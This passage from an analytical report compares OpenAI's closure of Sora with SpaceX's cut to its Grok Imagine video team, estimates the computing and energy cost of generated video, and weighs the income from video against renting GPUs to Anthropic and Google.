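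There are some signs of trouble with staff and customers. Forty-five employees left Cursor between April and late August, although Pearl notes that the company hired more people than it lost. Before the two products merged, a researcher found that the Grok Build terminal tool was uploading users' entire code repositories to cloud storage. In a test on a 12-gigabyte repository, it sent more than 5 gigabytes to storage while exchanging 192 kilobytes with the model. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*. The division later changed this behaviour, but companies that guard their code may still be wary of the tool.

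The evidence on Grok Bot is thinner. SpaceX does not appear to have published how many people use it or how much it earns, and the praise in the launch announcement came from the division's own employees. At launch, only subscribers to three premium plans could use it, and large companies had to join a waiting list. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) noted that the division had not explained how companies could control a Bot's access or review its actions.

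By late November the division had answered many of those questions. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot security* describes controls that let large customers restrict the websites a Bot can reach, enforce Auto Review and record the Bot's actions. Recording is off by default, so a company can use it to trace a Bot's mistake only if it turned recording on beforehand.

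## Why OpenAI closed Sora, and how far the comparison holds

OpenAI made much the same choice in March 2026, when it closed Sora and gave up video to put more chips into coding and business tools. The closure is the obvious precedent for SpaceX's decision, and it is better documented because OpenAI announced it publicly and the Wall Street Journal soon reported the reasons for it.

### Sora's launch and decline

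OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025, alongside a new model that generated speech and sound effects to match the video (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025). People could make short videos in the app and scroll through other people's. AP (2026) saw the app as an attempt to win some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that goes to TikTok, YouTube and Instagram.

The Sora app passed a million downloads in five days even though new users needed an invitation, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly hemorrhages $15 million/day on AI slop videos*. It reached the top of the US App Store, and by Halloween people had downloaded it about four million times.

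OpenAI soon had to ration Sora. In the autumn it capped free use at 30 videos a day and sold ten more for about $4, according to Particle.news' *Sora’s Compute Bill May Be $15 Million a Day, Analysts Estimate*. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, written after the closure announcement, gives a free allowance of about five ten-second videos a day, so OpenAI had probably tightened the cap. Subscribers paying $20 a month could make a limited number of 15-second clips at 720p. Those paying $200 got a more advanced model, Sora 2 Pro, with 25-second clips at 1080p.

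Interest in Sora faded within weeks. New downloads fell 32 percent from November to December, usually a strong month for apps, according to the analytics firm Appfigures, cited in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* puts February downloads about 66 percent below November's level and the app's lifetime revenue at between $1.4 million and $2.1 million. Daily users peaked at about a million, then fell below 500,000, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Kotaku summarises.

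### The closure and the end of the Disney deal

OpenAI announced on 24 March that it would close Sora. VideoWeek (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the closure covered every product using the company's video models, including the developers' version and video inside ChatGPT. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI set the API's closing date for 24 September. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI told customers they could spend unused credits on Codex, its coding tool.

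The decision seems to have come suddenly. The Sora team had publicised new editing tools the week before, and OpenAI had presented new safety measures a day or two earlier.

Closing Sora also ended a partnership with Disney that was barely three months old. In December Disney had agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse and Cinderella for use in Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. The deal was entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares), with no cash licensing fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Disney planned to show Sora videos on Disney+ and to use Sora for marketing, special effects and planning scenes before filming.

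For OpenAI, the licence may have mattered as much as the investment, because few video generators could offer famous characters with the owner's permission. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* notes that Disney was then pursuing other AI companies over copyright and had sued Midjourney and MiniMax.

Accounts differ on how much warning Disney had. According to Kotaku's summary, it learned of the closure about an hour before the public did. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* cites reports that teams from the two companies met about a joint project on the Monday and that Disney's team learned of the closure half an hour later. Altman said he had told Disney's chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, and his predecessor, Bob Iger, in advance. On 2 April, Altman said the companies were still talking (Weprin, 2026, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Still in Talks With Disney*).

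### OpenAI's reasons and what reporters added

OpenAI gave a one-sentence public explanation. A spokesperson told Engadget that "as we focus and compute demand grows," the Sora research team would continue with "world simulation research to advance robotics". World simulation means training a model to predict how a physical scene will change, so that a robot can learn from it. The spokesperson did not mention losses, falling use or copyright.

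Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had been blunter the week before. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," Simo told employees, as quoted in EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership*. Simo wanted the company to focus on coding and business users.

Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) connected the closure to a possible stock market listing, which VideoWeek said could come as early as the fourth quarter. Investors would prefer business customers to a free video app that lost money. Closing Sora also removed a source of copyright claims and complaints from the families of dead celebrities whom users had put into videos.

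The Journal gives the most specific account of what happened to Sora's chips. Before the announcement, OpenAI had moved Sora's computing capacity to a new model, code-named Spud, that ran coding and business products. The Sora team had proposed training another video model for ChatGPT, but OpenAI looked at the cost and cancelled video generation altogether. The Decoder considers competition from Anthropic the deciding factor.

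Reporters disagree about how much the losses mattered. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* says OpenAI simply realised Sora would never make a profit. Tangermann, in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, instead takes the Journal's report to mean that OpenAI closed Sora because it was desperate for chips to run its coding and business products, not because of the bills or lawsuits.

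Tangermann's reading fits the order of events better. OpenAI had known since the launch that Sora lost money and attracted legal complaints, and it was still adding safety measures that week. But by March it also had a new model that needed chips. Falling use helps explain why OpenAI took the chips from Sora rather than another product.

### The $15 million and $1 million figures

Two very different estimates of Sora's daily cost are in circulation. The larger comes from an article that Forbes (2025) published on 10 November, about six weeks after the launch. OpenAI declined to share usage data or comment on the estimate, so Forbes worked from analysts' assumptions:

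1. A ten-second video takes about 40 minutes of GPU time, for example ten minutes on four GPUs at once. Renting a GPU costs just under $2 an hour, so each video costs about $1.30. This estimate came from Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald.
2. The app has 4.5 million users, and a quarter of them post ten videos a day on average. A. J. Kourabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis suggested those proportions. They give about 11.3 million videos a day.
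3. At $1.30 each, those videos cost nearly $15 million a day, or $5.4 billion a year.

The estimate of $1.30 per video has some support. Kourabi thought it reasonable, and OpenAI was charging developers $1 for a ten-second Sora 2 clip and $3 for one from Sora 2 Pro. If the estimate is right, OpenAI was losing money even on the extra clips it sold at ten for $4, or 40 cents each. About 15 standard clips would have cost it as much as a subscriber's $20 monthly fee.

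The number of videos is much less reliable. The 4.5 million "users" closely match the number of downloads at the time, and many people who download an app soon stop opening it. If a quarter of the 4.5 million posted every day, that would be about 1.1 million people, more than the Journal's figure for everyone who used Sora on its busiest days. The estimate also implies that Sora kept more than 300,000 GPUs running around the clock. Forbes left out unposted drafts and videos that Sora's filters blocked, which would raise the cost, but probably not by enough to offset the inflated number of users.

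The smaller figure comes from the Journal, which reported at the end of March that "Sora was losing roughly a million dollars a day", citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Most later mentions, including the discussion on X that Musk joined on 30 March, seem to trace back to that report. The source may have seen internal accounts, but the Journal didn't explain how the figure was calculated. It is unclear whether it includes training and salaries, or how OpenAI divided subscription income between Sora and ChatGPT.

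Sora's income was far too small to explain the gap between the two figures, even though one is a cost and the other a loss. Timing and usage explain more of it. Forbes described a new app near its peak with a generous free allowance, while the Journal's source was probably describing a service with half as many users and tighter limits. At $1.30 a clip, $1 million a day would pay for about 770,000 videos, or roughly one and a half for each of 500,000 daily users. That is plausible for an app where many people only watch, so both figures could reflect roughly the same cost per video.

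For the decision in March, the Journal's figure deserves more weight. It is closer in time, apparently comes from someone with inside knowledge, and fits the reported number of users. Forbes's total is best treated as a high estimate for the launch period, although its cost per video is still useful. Bill Peebles, then head of Sora, said on 30 October 2025 that the economics were "completely unsustainable", so Forbes was right that the early losses were heavy.

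The choice of loss figure also affects how to read OpenAI's motives. A loss of $5.4 billion would have been an emergency, at more than a quarter of the company's projected annual revenue of about $20 billion. A loss of $1 million a day is about $365 million a year, or less than 2 percent of that revenue, which OpenAI could have sustained for some time if it had still believed in the product. But if all of that money went on GPUs at just under $2 an hour, Sora was occupying about 21,000 GPUs that OpenAI could reassign to Spud immediately.

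### OpenAI and video since the closure

OpenAI does not appear to have released another video generator. The closest thing is the GIF feature in Images 2.6, an image model released on 5 November. According to Sina's *OpenAI发布Images 2.6* (2026), ChatGPT can now make animated GIFs from a description or a photograph, and users can change the speed, edit single frames or animate a rough sketch. A GIF is silent and usually lasts a few seconds, so this is a small step back towards video.

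Sora may return under another owner. In September The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Peebles was starting a company with Katzenberg, a Hollywood producer, to train video models for filmmakers. On 12 October The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to hand Sora to that company, which would turn it into a professional film tool. Sina's *消息称OpenAI计划“复活”Sora* (2026) adds that the two sides had not agreed terms. It was also unclear whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, the learned numbers it needs to run. Without the weights, the start-up would get little more than a well-known name and perhaps some software.

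OpenAI also sells its general models to companies that make video products. In September it publicised Higgsfield AI's use of GPT-6 Astra to help small businesses create video advertisements and to speed up its own engineering (OpenAI's *Higgsfield AI ships new video features in a day with GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI therefore earns some income from the video market without having its own video model.

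### How the two retreats compare

| | OpenAI and Sora | SpaceX and Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|
| Product | App and website closed in April, API due to close in September | Still open, and now also inside the main Grok assistant |
| Staff | Research team moved to world simulation for robotics | About 60 people laid off, a few kept for maintenance |
| Finances | Loss of about $1 million a day, according to one unnamed person | Positive gross margin, according to Musk in March |
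| Chips before the cut | Moved to the Spud model | Team's share already shrinking |
| Next video model | Cancelled | No dedicated team left to build one |

OpenAI closed Sora but kept the researchers, while SpaceX kept its product and laid off researchers. Closing Sora freed the GPUs that had been generating clips for the public, probably most of the GPUs Sora used. SpaceX's layoffs save less computing power because Grok Imagine is still running.

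OpenAI's choice is more consistent with a belief that video matters to AI in the long run, since it stopped paying for entertainment but continued the research. Stealth Optional's *Open AI's Sora Was Losing $1M per Day* (2026) reported that the team would apparently avoid layoffs, but Peebles had left by September and was planning to train video models elsewhere.

The financial claims are hard to compare. Neither company has published accounts for its video tool, and Musk's gross margin excludes training and salaries, which the Journal's figure may include. So both claims could be true even if the two businesses were similar.

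Grok Imagine's videos probably cost far less to make than Sora's. xAI said Grok Imagine made about 41 million videos a day in January. At the $1.30 per video that Forbes estimated for Sora, those would have cost more than $50 million a day, which xAI could hardly have afforded. Grok Imagine's clips were also shorter and its model faster. Sora's losses are therefore poor evidence that Grok Imagine lost money too.

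When OpenAI closed Sora, it was also further behind its competitors than xAI was. Sora 2 Pro stood 19th in Artificial Analysis's text-to-video ranking, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. xAI was still among the leaders that spring.

The closest parallel is in how the companies used their chips. Both wanted to catch up with Anthropic in coding, and both took computing power away from video before they acted publicly. But OpenAI already had a large business ready to use the chips, while SpaceX's coding business was newer and relied heavily on other companies' models. SpaceX was also renting GPUs to Anthropic. Sora's closure shows that a company with strong coding products may give coding priority over video. Whether the same holds for SpaceX depends on how much it can earn from its own chips.

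No direct link between the two decisions has been established. The reported reasons for SpaceX's cut are internal, namely Musk's revenue-per-GPU rule and the "critical business priorities" in Nicolls's memo. The clearest connection suggests the opposite influence, since Musk answered OpenAI's exit in March by promising to expand. As late as 12 October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* named xAI and Google as the rivals that had pushed ahead with video after OpenAI stopped. Musk certainly knew about Sora's closure and may have reconsidered it later, but pressure from Anthropic and a shortage of chips could have led both companies to the same conclusion independently.

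## How much computing a generated video takes

How much SpaceX can earn from its chips depends partly on how much chip time each clip takes. The company does not appear to have published that figure for Grok Imagine, but researchers have measured it for video generators that anyone can download. Most of these are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps until a video remains. They need a lot of computing, and the amount rises much faster than the length of the clip.

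### How a diffusion model makes a clip

Suppose a user asks for a ten-second clip at 1280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames a second. The finished clip has 240 frames and more than 660 million colour values. Processing all of them directly would take far too long, so the model works on a compressed version. The steps below follow Wan 2.1, an open model that Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, analysed in detail:

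1. A text encoder turns the request into numbers that represent its meaning.
2. The software fills a compressed grid with random noise. The grid is 8 times smaller than the final video in width and height and 4 times shorter in time, which gives 160 by 90 positions in each of 60 time slices. With 16 numbers at each position, it holds about 14 million numbers.
3. The software cuts every slice into patches of 2 by 2 positions. Each patch becomes a token, the unit of data the model processes. There are 3,600 tokens in a slice and 216,000 in the whole clip.
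4. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, processes all the tokens together and estimates the noise in them. The software removes some of that noise and runs the transformer again. Wan normally takes 50 of these denoising steps.
5. A decoder expands the cleaned grid into 240 full-size frames.

Each denoising step in Wan takes two passes through the transformer, one with the user's request and one without it. The software exaggerates the difference between the two results to make the video follow the request more closely. A clip made in 50 steps therefore takes 100 passes, and every pass covers all 216,000 tokens. The text encoder and the decoder add little computation because they don't run at every step.

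Wan 2.1 makes silent video. Other systems add sound with a separate model or generate it together with the pictures, as Grok Imagine Video 1.5 does. Delavande and colleagues noted that the energy needed to generate sound was still unexplored. Sound probably takes little energy, since a soundtrack contains far less data than the pictures.

### Why longer and sharper clips cost so much more

Most of the work in each pass is attention, the part of a transformer that compares every token with every other. These comparisons let the model keep a face or a coat the same from the first second to the last. With 216,000 tokens, there are about 47 billion pairs. Each of the 32 layers in the small version of Wan compares all the pairs once per pass, which makes 3,200 times over 100 passes.

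Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of pairs, because twice as many tokens each have twice as many others to compare with. The rest of the work handles each token separately and only doubles. In Delavande and colleagues' count, leaving out a small term for the text, one layer needs about

4n²d + 28nd²

arithmetic operations, where n is the number of tokens and d is how many numbers describe each one (2,048 in this model). The first term is the comparisons and the second is everything else. They are equal at about 14,000 tokens, which is less than a second of 720p video. At 216,000 tokens, the comparisons make up about 94 percent of the work.

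Generating the whole clip takes about 1.3 billion billion operations. In the tests, Wan ran at about 46 percent of the theoretical top speed of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU. At that rate, one H100 would need about 48 minutes and 560 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity. An analyst assumed a similar time, 40 minutes, for a ten-second Sora clip. The similarity may be a coincidence, since OpenAI had not disclosed Sora's size or how it ran the model.

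The same formula gives these figures for other clips:

| Clip at 24 frames a second | Tokens | Pairs, relative to the example | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, 832 by 480 | 93,600 | 0.19 | 10 minutes |
| 6 seconds, 1280 by 720 | 129,600 | 0.36 | 18 minutes |
| 10 seconds, 1280 by 720 | 216,000 | 1 | 48 minutes |
| 20 seconds, 1280 by 720 | 432,000 | 4 | 3.1 hours |
| 10 seconds, 1920 by 1080 | 486,000 | 5.1 | 3.9 hours |
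| 10 seconds, 2560 by 1440 | 864,000 | 16 | 12 hours |

These times are calculated for a small model without the speed-ups that commercial services use, so the ratios between the rows are more useful than the times. A video twice as long takes nearly four times as long to generate. A video with twice the width and height takes about 15 times as long, because it has four times as many tokens.

One 20-second clip therefore takes almost twice as much computing as two 10-second clips. This may be one reason Grok Imagine's Agent Mode built longer films by joining six-second clips. Making the seven-minute *Odyssey* episode in one piece would have taken 28 times as many comparisons as making 28 separate 15-second clips. But when clips are made separately, the model cannot compare a face in one with the same face in another, so people have to find and fix the mismatches.

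Moving from 720p to 1080p, as Grok Imagine did in July, would require almost five times as much computing if the model generated every pixel directly. A service can avoid much of that increase by generating a lower-resolution video and enlarging it with a model that needs less computing. xAI does not seem to have said which method it used.

### Measured energy and time

Delavande and colleagues tested their formula on an H100 by varying one setting at a time. Resolution ranged from 256 by 256 to 3520 by 1980, length from 4 to 100 frames, and the number of denoising steps from 1 to 200. For each setting they averaged five runs after two warm-up runs. The predicted times were off by an average of 14 percent when they varied resolution, 10.5 percent when they varied length and 2 percent when they varied steps. Their highest-resolution clips contained more tokens than the ten-second example above,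 so the 48-minute estimate lies within the range they tested.

They then ran seven open models at their default settings with 50 prompts each. The small Wan model, which has 1.3 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), took nearly seven minutes and used about 90 Wh to make a 5.4-second clip at 720p. That is enough to run a 1,000-watt microwave oven for more than five minutes. The 14-billion-parameter version took 31 minutes and used 415 Wh for a clip of the same size.

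At the other extreme, LTX-Video made a five-second clip at a lower resolution in about ten seconds, using less than 4 Wh. The choice of model can affect energy use more than the length of the clip does. However, the researchers did not compare quality, so a clip that uses little energy may not be good enough to replace one that uses more.

Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, ran newer tests on H100s and on Nvidia's more recent B200. They chose the most energy-efficient setup for each model and counted only the GPUs' energy use. A video took between 7 and 320 Wh. HunyuanVideo used the most, four times as much as the large Wan model, which has about as many parameters but made its video at 480p. Chung and colleagues attributed HunyuanVideo's high energy use to its 720p resolution and 129 frames.

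The B200 cut energy use for video by a median of 4 percent at matched speed limits, compared with 35 percent for language models. It can still make clips faster, which helps when speed matters more than electricity use.

Less is known about commercial services. For Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), researchers asked all the leading developers for data or methods and received no substantive reply. The best substitutes are estimates. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, list several for an eight-second 720p clip, taken from a July study by Jegham, Gamazaychikov and Luccioni:

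| Model | Estimated energy per clip |
|---|---|
| Google's Veo 3 | 31 Wh |
| Google's Veo 3.1 | 40 Wh |
| ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 | 102 Wh |
| Wan 2.1, large version | 383 Wh |
| HunyuanVideo | 411 Wh |

The July study inferred these numbers from the models' designs and visible settings, without measuring energy use on the companies' servers. The estimates suggest that a good commercial service needs much less energy than an open model running without special tuning.

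Most clips are also smaller than these. Coignion and colleagues collected details of 3.3 million public Sora videos and found that 76 percent lasted five seconds and 80 percent were at 480p. For that mix, they estimated an average of 24 Wh and about two minutes of GPU time per clip. Including idle GPUs, other equipment, cooling, storage and training, they put the total at about 100 Wh per clip.

Idle time is unavoidable because a service needs enough GPUs for its busiest hours. The researchers compared average activity with the peak and found that GPUs sufficient for the busiest hours would be generating video about 62 percent of the time at Sora and 46 percent at HeyGen, another video service. A company with other work to do can use some of the spare time, but only if it can move jobs between GPUs quickly.

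Their estimates also suggest how much computing the layoffs could save. They attributed about a third of the industry's electricity for video generation to training and development, and nearly all the rest to making clips. Grok Imagine's training share was probably lower, because it produced more than half of the videos they counted. If so, ending development would free only a minority of its chips. The training figure is uncertain because it comes from a few small open models and an assumed number of training runs.

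### Clips compared with images, chatbot answers and coding tasks

A video takes far more energy than an image. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of earlier research, gives about 0.3 Wh of GPU energy for an image from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Delavande and colleagues cite an average of 2.9 Wh per image from an older survey of image models. Their small Wan clip took roughly 300 times the first figure and 30 times the second.

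The review also repeats a much higher figure of 3.4 million joules, or over 900 Wh, for a five-second clip from CogVideoX. That is nearly three times the highest result in Chung and colleagues' tests. Delavande and colleagues measured only about 25 Wh for one version of CogVideoX, although that clip had just 49 small frames. The 900 Wh figure may describe a higher-resolution version run in an inefficient setup, and it is a poor guide to how much energy a commercial clip takes.

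The gap between video and chatbot answers is even larger. Chung and colleagues found that an ordinary chatbot answer used an average of 0.05 Wh of GPU energy. Answering a harder problem with step-by-step reasoning used 1.3 Wh, because the model wrote about ten times as many tokens and could serve fewer users at once.

Coding agents are different because they call a model repeatedly and reread their earlier work each time. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 50 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The agent used a 27-billion-parameter model on a server with two GPUs. The average task took 830 Wh, about nine times as much as the small Wan clip.

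That figure is high for a shared service, because the server handled one task at a time and kept drawing power while the agent ran tests. The agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same server did when answering many chat requests at once. If the agent had matched that efficiency, each task would have taken about 13 Wh. A real service probably falls between the two figures, because rereading a long record of earlier work takes energy even on a busy server.

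Small models can use much less energy. *AgentStop* (Pham et al., 2026) measured about 3 Wh for a failed SWE-bench run on a consumer device. The model solved fewer than one in five tasks, so it also used much of its energy on failed runs.

The only energy figures for a leading commercial agent are estimates based on users' own records. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) counted the tokens in Claude Code sessions and estimated a median of 41 Wh per session. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated a median of about 600 Wh, with a range of 250 to 1,200 Wh. Hausfather's sessions used far more tokens, around ten million each compared with 592,000 in Couch's.

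| Task | Energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answer | 0.05 Wh | GPU measurement, Chung and colleagues |
| Answer with long reasoning | 1.3 Wh | GPU measurement, Chung and colleagues |
| Image | 0.3 to 2.9 Wh | Earlier studies |
| Eight-second clip from Veo 3 | 31 Wh | Estimate from the model's design |
| Five-second clip from the small Wan model | 90 Wh | Computer measurement, Delavande and colleagues |
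| Claude Code session | 41 to 600 Wh | Estimates from token counts, Couch and The Climate Brink |
| Coding task on an unshared server | 830 Wh | Server measurement, Luo and colleagues |

The figures cover different equipment, so only large differences between them are meaningful. A Claude Code session seems to use about as much energy as one to twenty Veo 3 clips. Video uses a lot of energy compared with chat, but not compared with the agents SpaceX now prefers. The case for moving chips from video to coding therefore has to depend on what customers pay for each.

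Coding does have one technical advantage, since a text model becomes more efficient as more people use it. To write each token, the GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and one fetch can serve many users. Chung and colleagues found that grouping requests this way could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five.

Generating a single video already keeps a GPU's arithmetic units busy, so generating several at once improves efficiency very little. Coignion and colleagues cite a finding that energy per clip varied by only 3.3 percent when a model made between one and four clips at a time. Twice as many clips therefore need roughly twice as much GPU time, whereas each GPU running Grok Build can serve more users if the product attracts them.

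### Ways to reduce the cost

Cutting the number of denoising steps saves the most computing. In distillation, developers train a second model to produce in a few steps what the original produced in 50. Delavande and colleagues found that generation time was almost exactly proportional to the number of steps. If distillation reduced the 100 passes in the ten-second example to four, the time would fall from 48 minutes to about two. With fewer steps, the model has fewer opportunities to correct errors, and distilled models often produce less detail or less varied movement.

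Even a distilled model's energy use can be cut further. *Accelerating Video Diffusion via Training-Free Trajectory Routing* (2026) describes TRACK, a method that needs no retraining and cut the energy used per video by 45 to 60 percent in tests on an Nvidia A100. It saved up to 54 Wh per clip on models with many steps and just over 1 Wh on heavily distilled ones. These figures imply that, without TRACK, the distilled models used only about 2 Wh per clip, while the most energy-intensive of the many-step models used about 100 Wh. Distillation may not explain the whole gap, because the models may also have differed in size and resolution.

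Because neighbouring steps are similar, the software can save some results from one step and reuse them in the next, which is called caching. Wan's developers reported savings of up to 1.62 times from caching, according to Delavande and colleagues. Reusing results for too long can blur details or make movement less smooth, because the saved results no longer match the changing video.

Lower numerical precision means storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which lets the GPU process them faster. Wan's developers reported a speed-up of about 1.27 times without loss of quality. If this gain multiplies with the gain from caching, the two together would roughly halve the time for the example clip.

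Lower precision does not always save energy. When Chung and colleagues tested language models on groups of 8 to 16 requests, the 8-bit versions used 13 to 56 percent more energy. Converting the numbers took extra work, and the groups were too small for the GPUs to benefit from the higher speed. Video models probably avoid this problem because generating one clip can use a GPU's full capacity.

Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons by comparing each token with only some of the others, such as those nearby in the picture and in time. If the model compared a tenth of the pairs in the ten-second example, total computing would fall by a factor of about six, and the time to about eight minutes. If each token were compared with a fixed number of others, doubling the video's length would only double the computing. However, the model may miss connections between distant moments, so someone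 might leave the picture and come back in a different shirt.

Commercial services probably combine several of these methods. Without them, an eight-second 720p clip would take 366 Wh, according to Coignion and colleagues' version of the Wan formula. The estimate for Seedance 1.5 is about a quarter of that, and the estimate for Veo 3 is about a twelfth, though differences between the models may explain some of the gap.

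Halving the computing per clip saves nothing if users then generate twice as many clips to get a good one. Carbon Trust reported that Coca-Cola's one-minute holiday advertisement for 2025 took 70,000 generated clips, according to its creators.

### Grok Imagine's design and speed

Grok Imagine may not use diffusion in this way. Aurora, xAI's image model from December 2024, is autoregressive. *xAI Grok Imagine*, a guide by the reseller ImagineArt, also describes it as a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each token.

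Atlas Cloud, another reseller, describes the video model the same way in *Grok Imagine Video Text-to-Video* and says that the model handles text, pictures, video and sound as one stream of tokens. Zhang (2026), in *xAI's Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Sets Benchmark in AI Video*, also says that version 1.5 uses an autoregressive Aurora engine. xAI does not appear to have published a technical paper on the video model. These accounts may be correct, or they may be based on what xAI said about Aurora's images rather than its videos.

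An autoregressive model could need far less computing because it processes each new token once and compares it only with earlier ones. For the same number of tokens, that is about 200 times fewer comparisons than in 100 full passes. Each new token still has more earlier tokens to be compared with, so the computing needed for a clip would rise faster than its length.

Generating tokens one at a time is slow. A six-second clip at 720p has about 130,000 tokens at the compression used in the example. Version 1.5 Fast makes such a clip in 25 seconds, which would take about 5,200 tokens a second. The server that Luo and colleagues tested generated about 48 tokens a second for a single user. Grok Imagine must therefore compress video much more heavily, generate many tokens at once, or use some diffusion. Some designs combine diffusion with sequential generation by making a video in short sections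 and removing the noise from each section in turn.

Outsiders also cannot calculate the GPU time from the 25-second wait, because they do not know how many chips xAI used for each clip. A company can split one clip across eight GPUs to finish it sooner, but this does not reduce the total computation.

Grok Imagine made about 41 million videos a day in January, and xAI told staff in February that the number was close to 50 million. Coignion and colleagues say Grok Imagine produced about four versions for each request, which means many of the clips took computing power to make but were never chosen by the user.

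The January clips were probably 480p, because they came before version 1.0, which introduced 720p. If all of them lasted six seconds and took as much computing as the small Wan model needs without speed-ups, generating them would have required about 110,000 H100s running around the clock. With savings like those estimated for Seedance 1.5 and Veo 3, the number falls to between about 9,000 and 31,000. This range assumes that Grok Imagine was about as efficient as its competitors, and it excludes idle time and training.

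By November the number could have been much lower, because xAI had restricted free use in March and the Imagine team's share of computing power was shrinking before the layoffs. Longer and sharper clips would have raised the number. Under the Wan formula, a ten-second 720p clip takes more than ten times as much computing as a six-second 480p clip.

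## What a chip earns from video, from coding and from rental

Anthropic and Google both rent GPUs from SpaceX, and filings about their contracts show roughly how much rent SpaceX earns per chip. That rent is a measure of the opportunity cost of the chips SpaceX uses for its own products, including Grok Imagine.

### The Anthropic and Google contracts

SpaceX disclosed its first terms with Anthropic in May, while preparing to sell shares. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By June the deal covered about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs in Colossus and a newer data centre, Colossus II. That number comes from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the two companies' filings.

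The companies then enlarged the deal. In its share-sale filing of 26 October, Anthropic put the total at up to $120.5 billion, over terms that run into 2029. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice after the agreements' fixed periods end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic would pay the full amount only if neither cancelled.

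Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in all. In return it gets roughly 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and the CPUs, memory and other equipment they need, Asianet Newsable reported from SpaceX's filing. CGTN (2026) reported that Google would pay a reduced fee until October. From the end of December, either side can cancel this contract too with 90 days' notice.

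Some press reports give a lower figure for Google. Ehsan, summarising the New York Times story of 23 November, puts Google's payments at about $800 million a month. ITHome, summarising the same story, gives $920 million and attributes that figure to SpaceX's filing.

Both numbers could be right. According to Particle News, the contract allowed Google to accept fewer GPUs and pay proportionally less if SpaceX failed to deliver them all by 30 September. A payment of $800 million would correspond to about 96,000 GPUs. The Times may instead have used an earlier, reduced fee. Neither explanation has been confirmed. The agreed rate is $920 million for 110,000 GPUs, and a shortfall in deliveries would not change the price per GPU.

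### The rent on one GPU

Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs and other equipment, or about $8,360 per GPU. A month has about 730 hours, so that is roughly $11.50 per GPU an hour. Part of that price is for the other equipment, but a video service would need most of it too.

Anthropic's June terms work out much cheaper than Google's, at about $3,850 per chip a month, or $5.25 an hour. That may be because Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, which has older, mismatched chips, while Google may be getting newer ones.

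Anthropic's current price per GPU is unknown because the companies do not appear to have published how many GPUs the enlarged deal covers. Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 370,000 GPUs at Google's rate, or about 800,000 at Anthropic's own June rate. SpaceX also has not said which chips run Grok Imagine. If they are older chips, $5.25 is probably the fairer benchmark for video.

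### How much video would match the rent

A video service's income from one GPU depends on three numbers:

revenue per GPU-hour = price per second × seconds made per GPU-hour × share of capacity sold

At an assumed price of 5 cents a second, a GPU would have to generate 230 seconds of sold video an hour to match Google's rent. xAI's actual launch price for developers in February was $4.20 a minute, or 7 cents a second. At that price, the GPU would need about 164 seconds an hour, or one ten-second clip every 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Matching Anthropic's June rate would take only 75 seconds an hour.

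Whether Grok Imagine can reach those rates depends on how many GPUs work on each clip, which xAI has not disclosed. Version 1.5 Fast makes a six-second clip in about 25 seconds. The table shows what each GPU would earn at 7 cents per second of video. The last column assumes that customers buy 60 percent of the video the chips could make, which is close to Coignion and colleagues' estimate of how busy Sora's GPUs were.

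| GPUs working on each clip | Seconds made per GPU-hour | Revenue per GPU-hour, all sold | Revenue per GPU-hour, 60% sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 864 | $60 | $36 |
| 2 | 432 | $30 | $18 |
| 4 | 216 | $15 | $9 |
| 8 | 108 | $7.60 | $4.50 |

With one or two GPUs per clip, selling video to developers would earn far more than renting out the chips. With four, it would earn more than Google's rent only if more than about 76 percent of the capacity sold. With eight, it would earn less than Google's rent even if all the capacity sold. Rental has the advantage that a tenant pays for the whole month, even if it leaves the chips idle at night.

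The table is only a rough guide. Some of the 25 seconds may be spent in a queue, and xAI may have changed its price since February.

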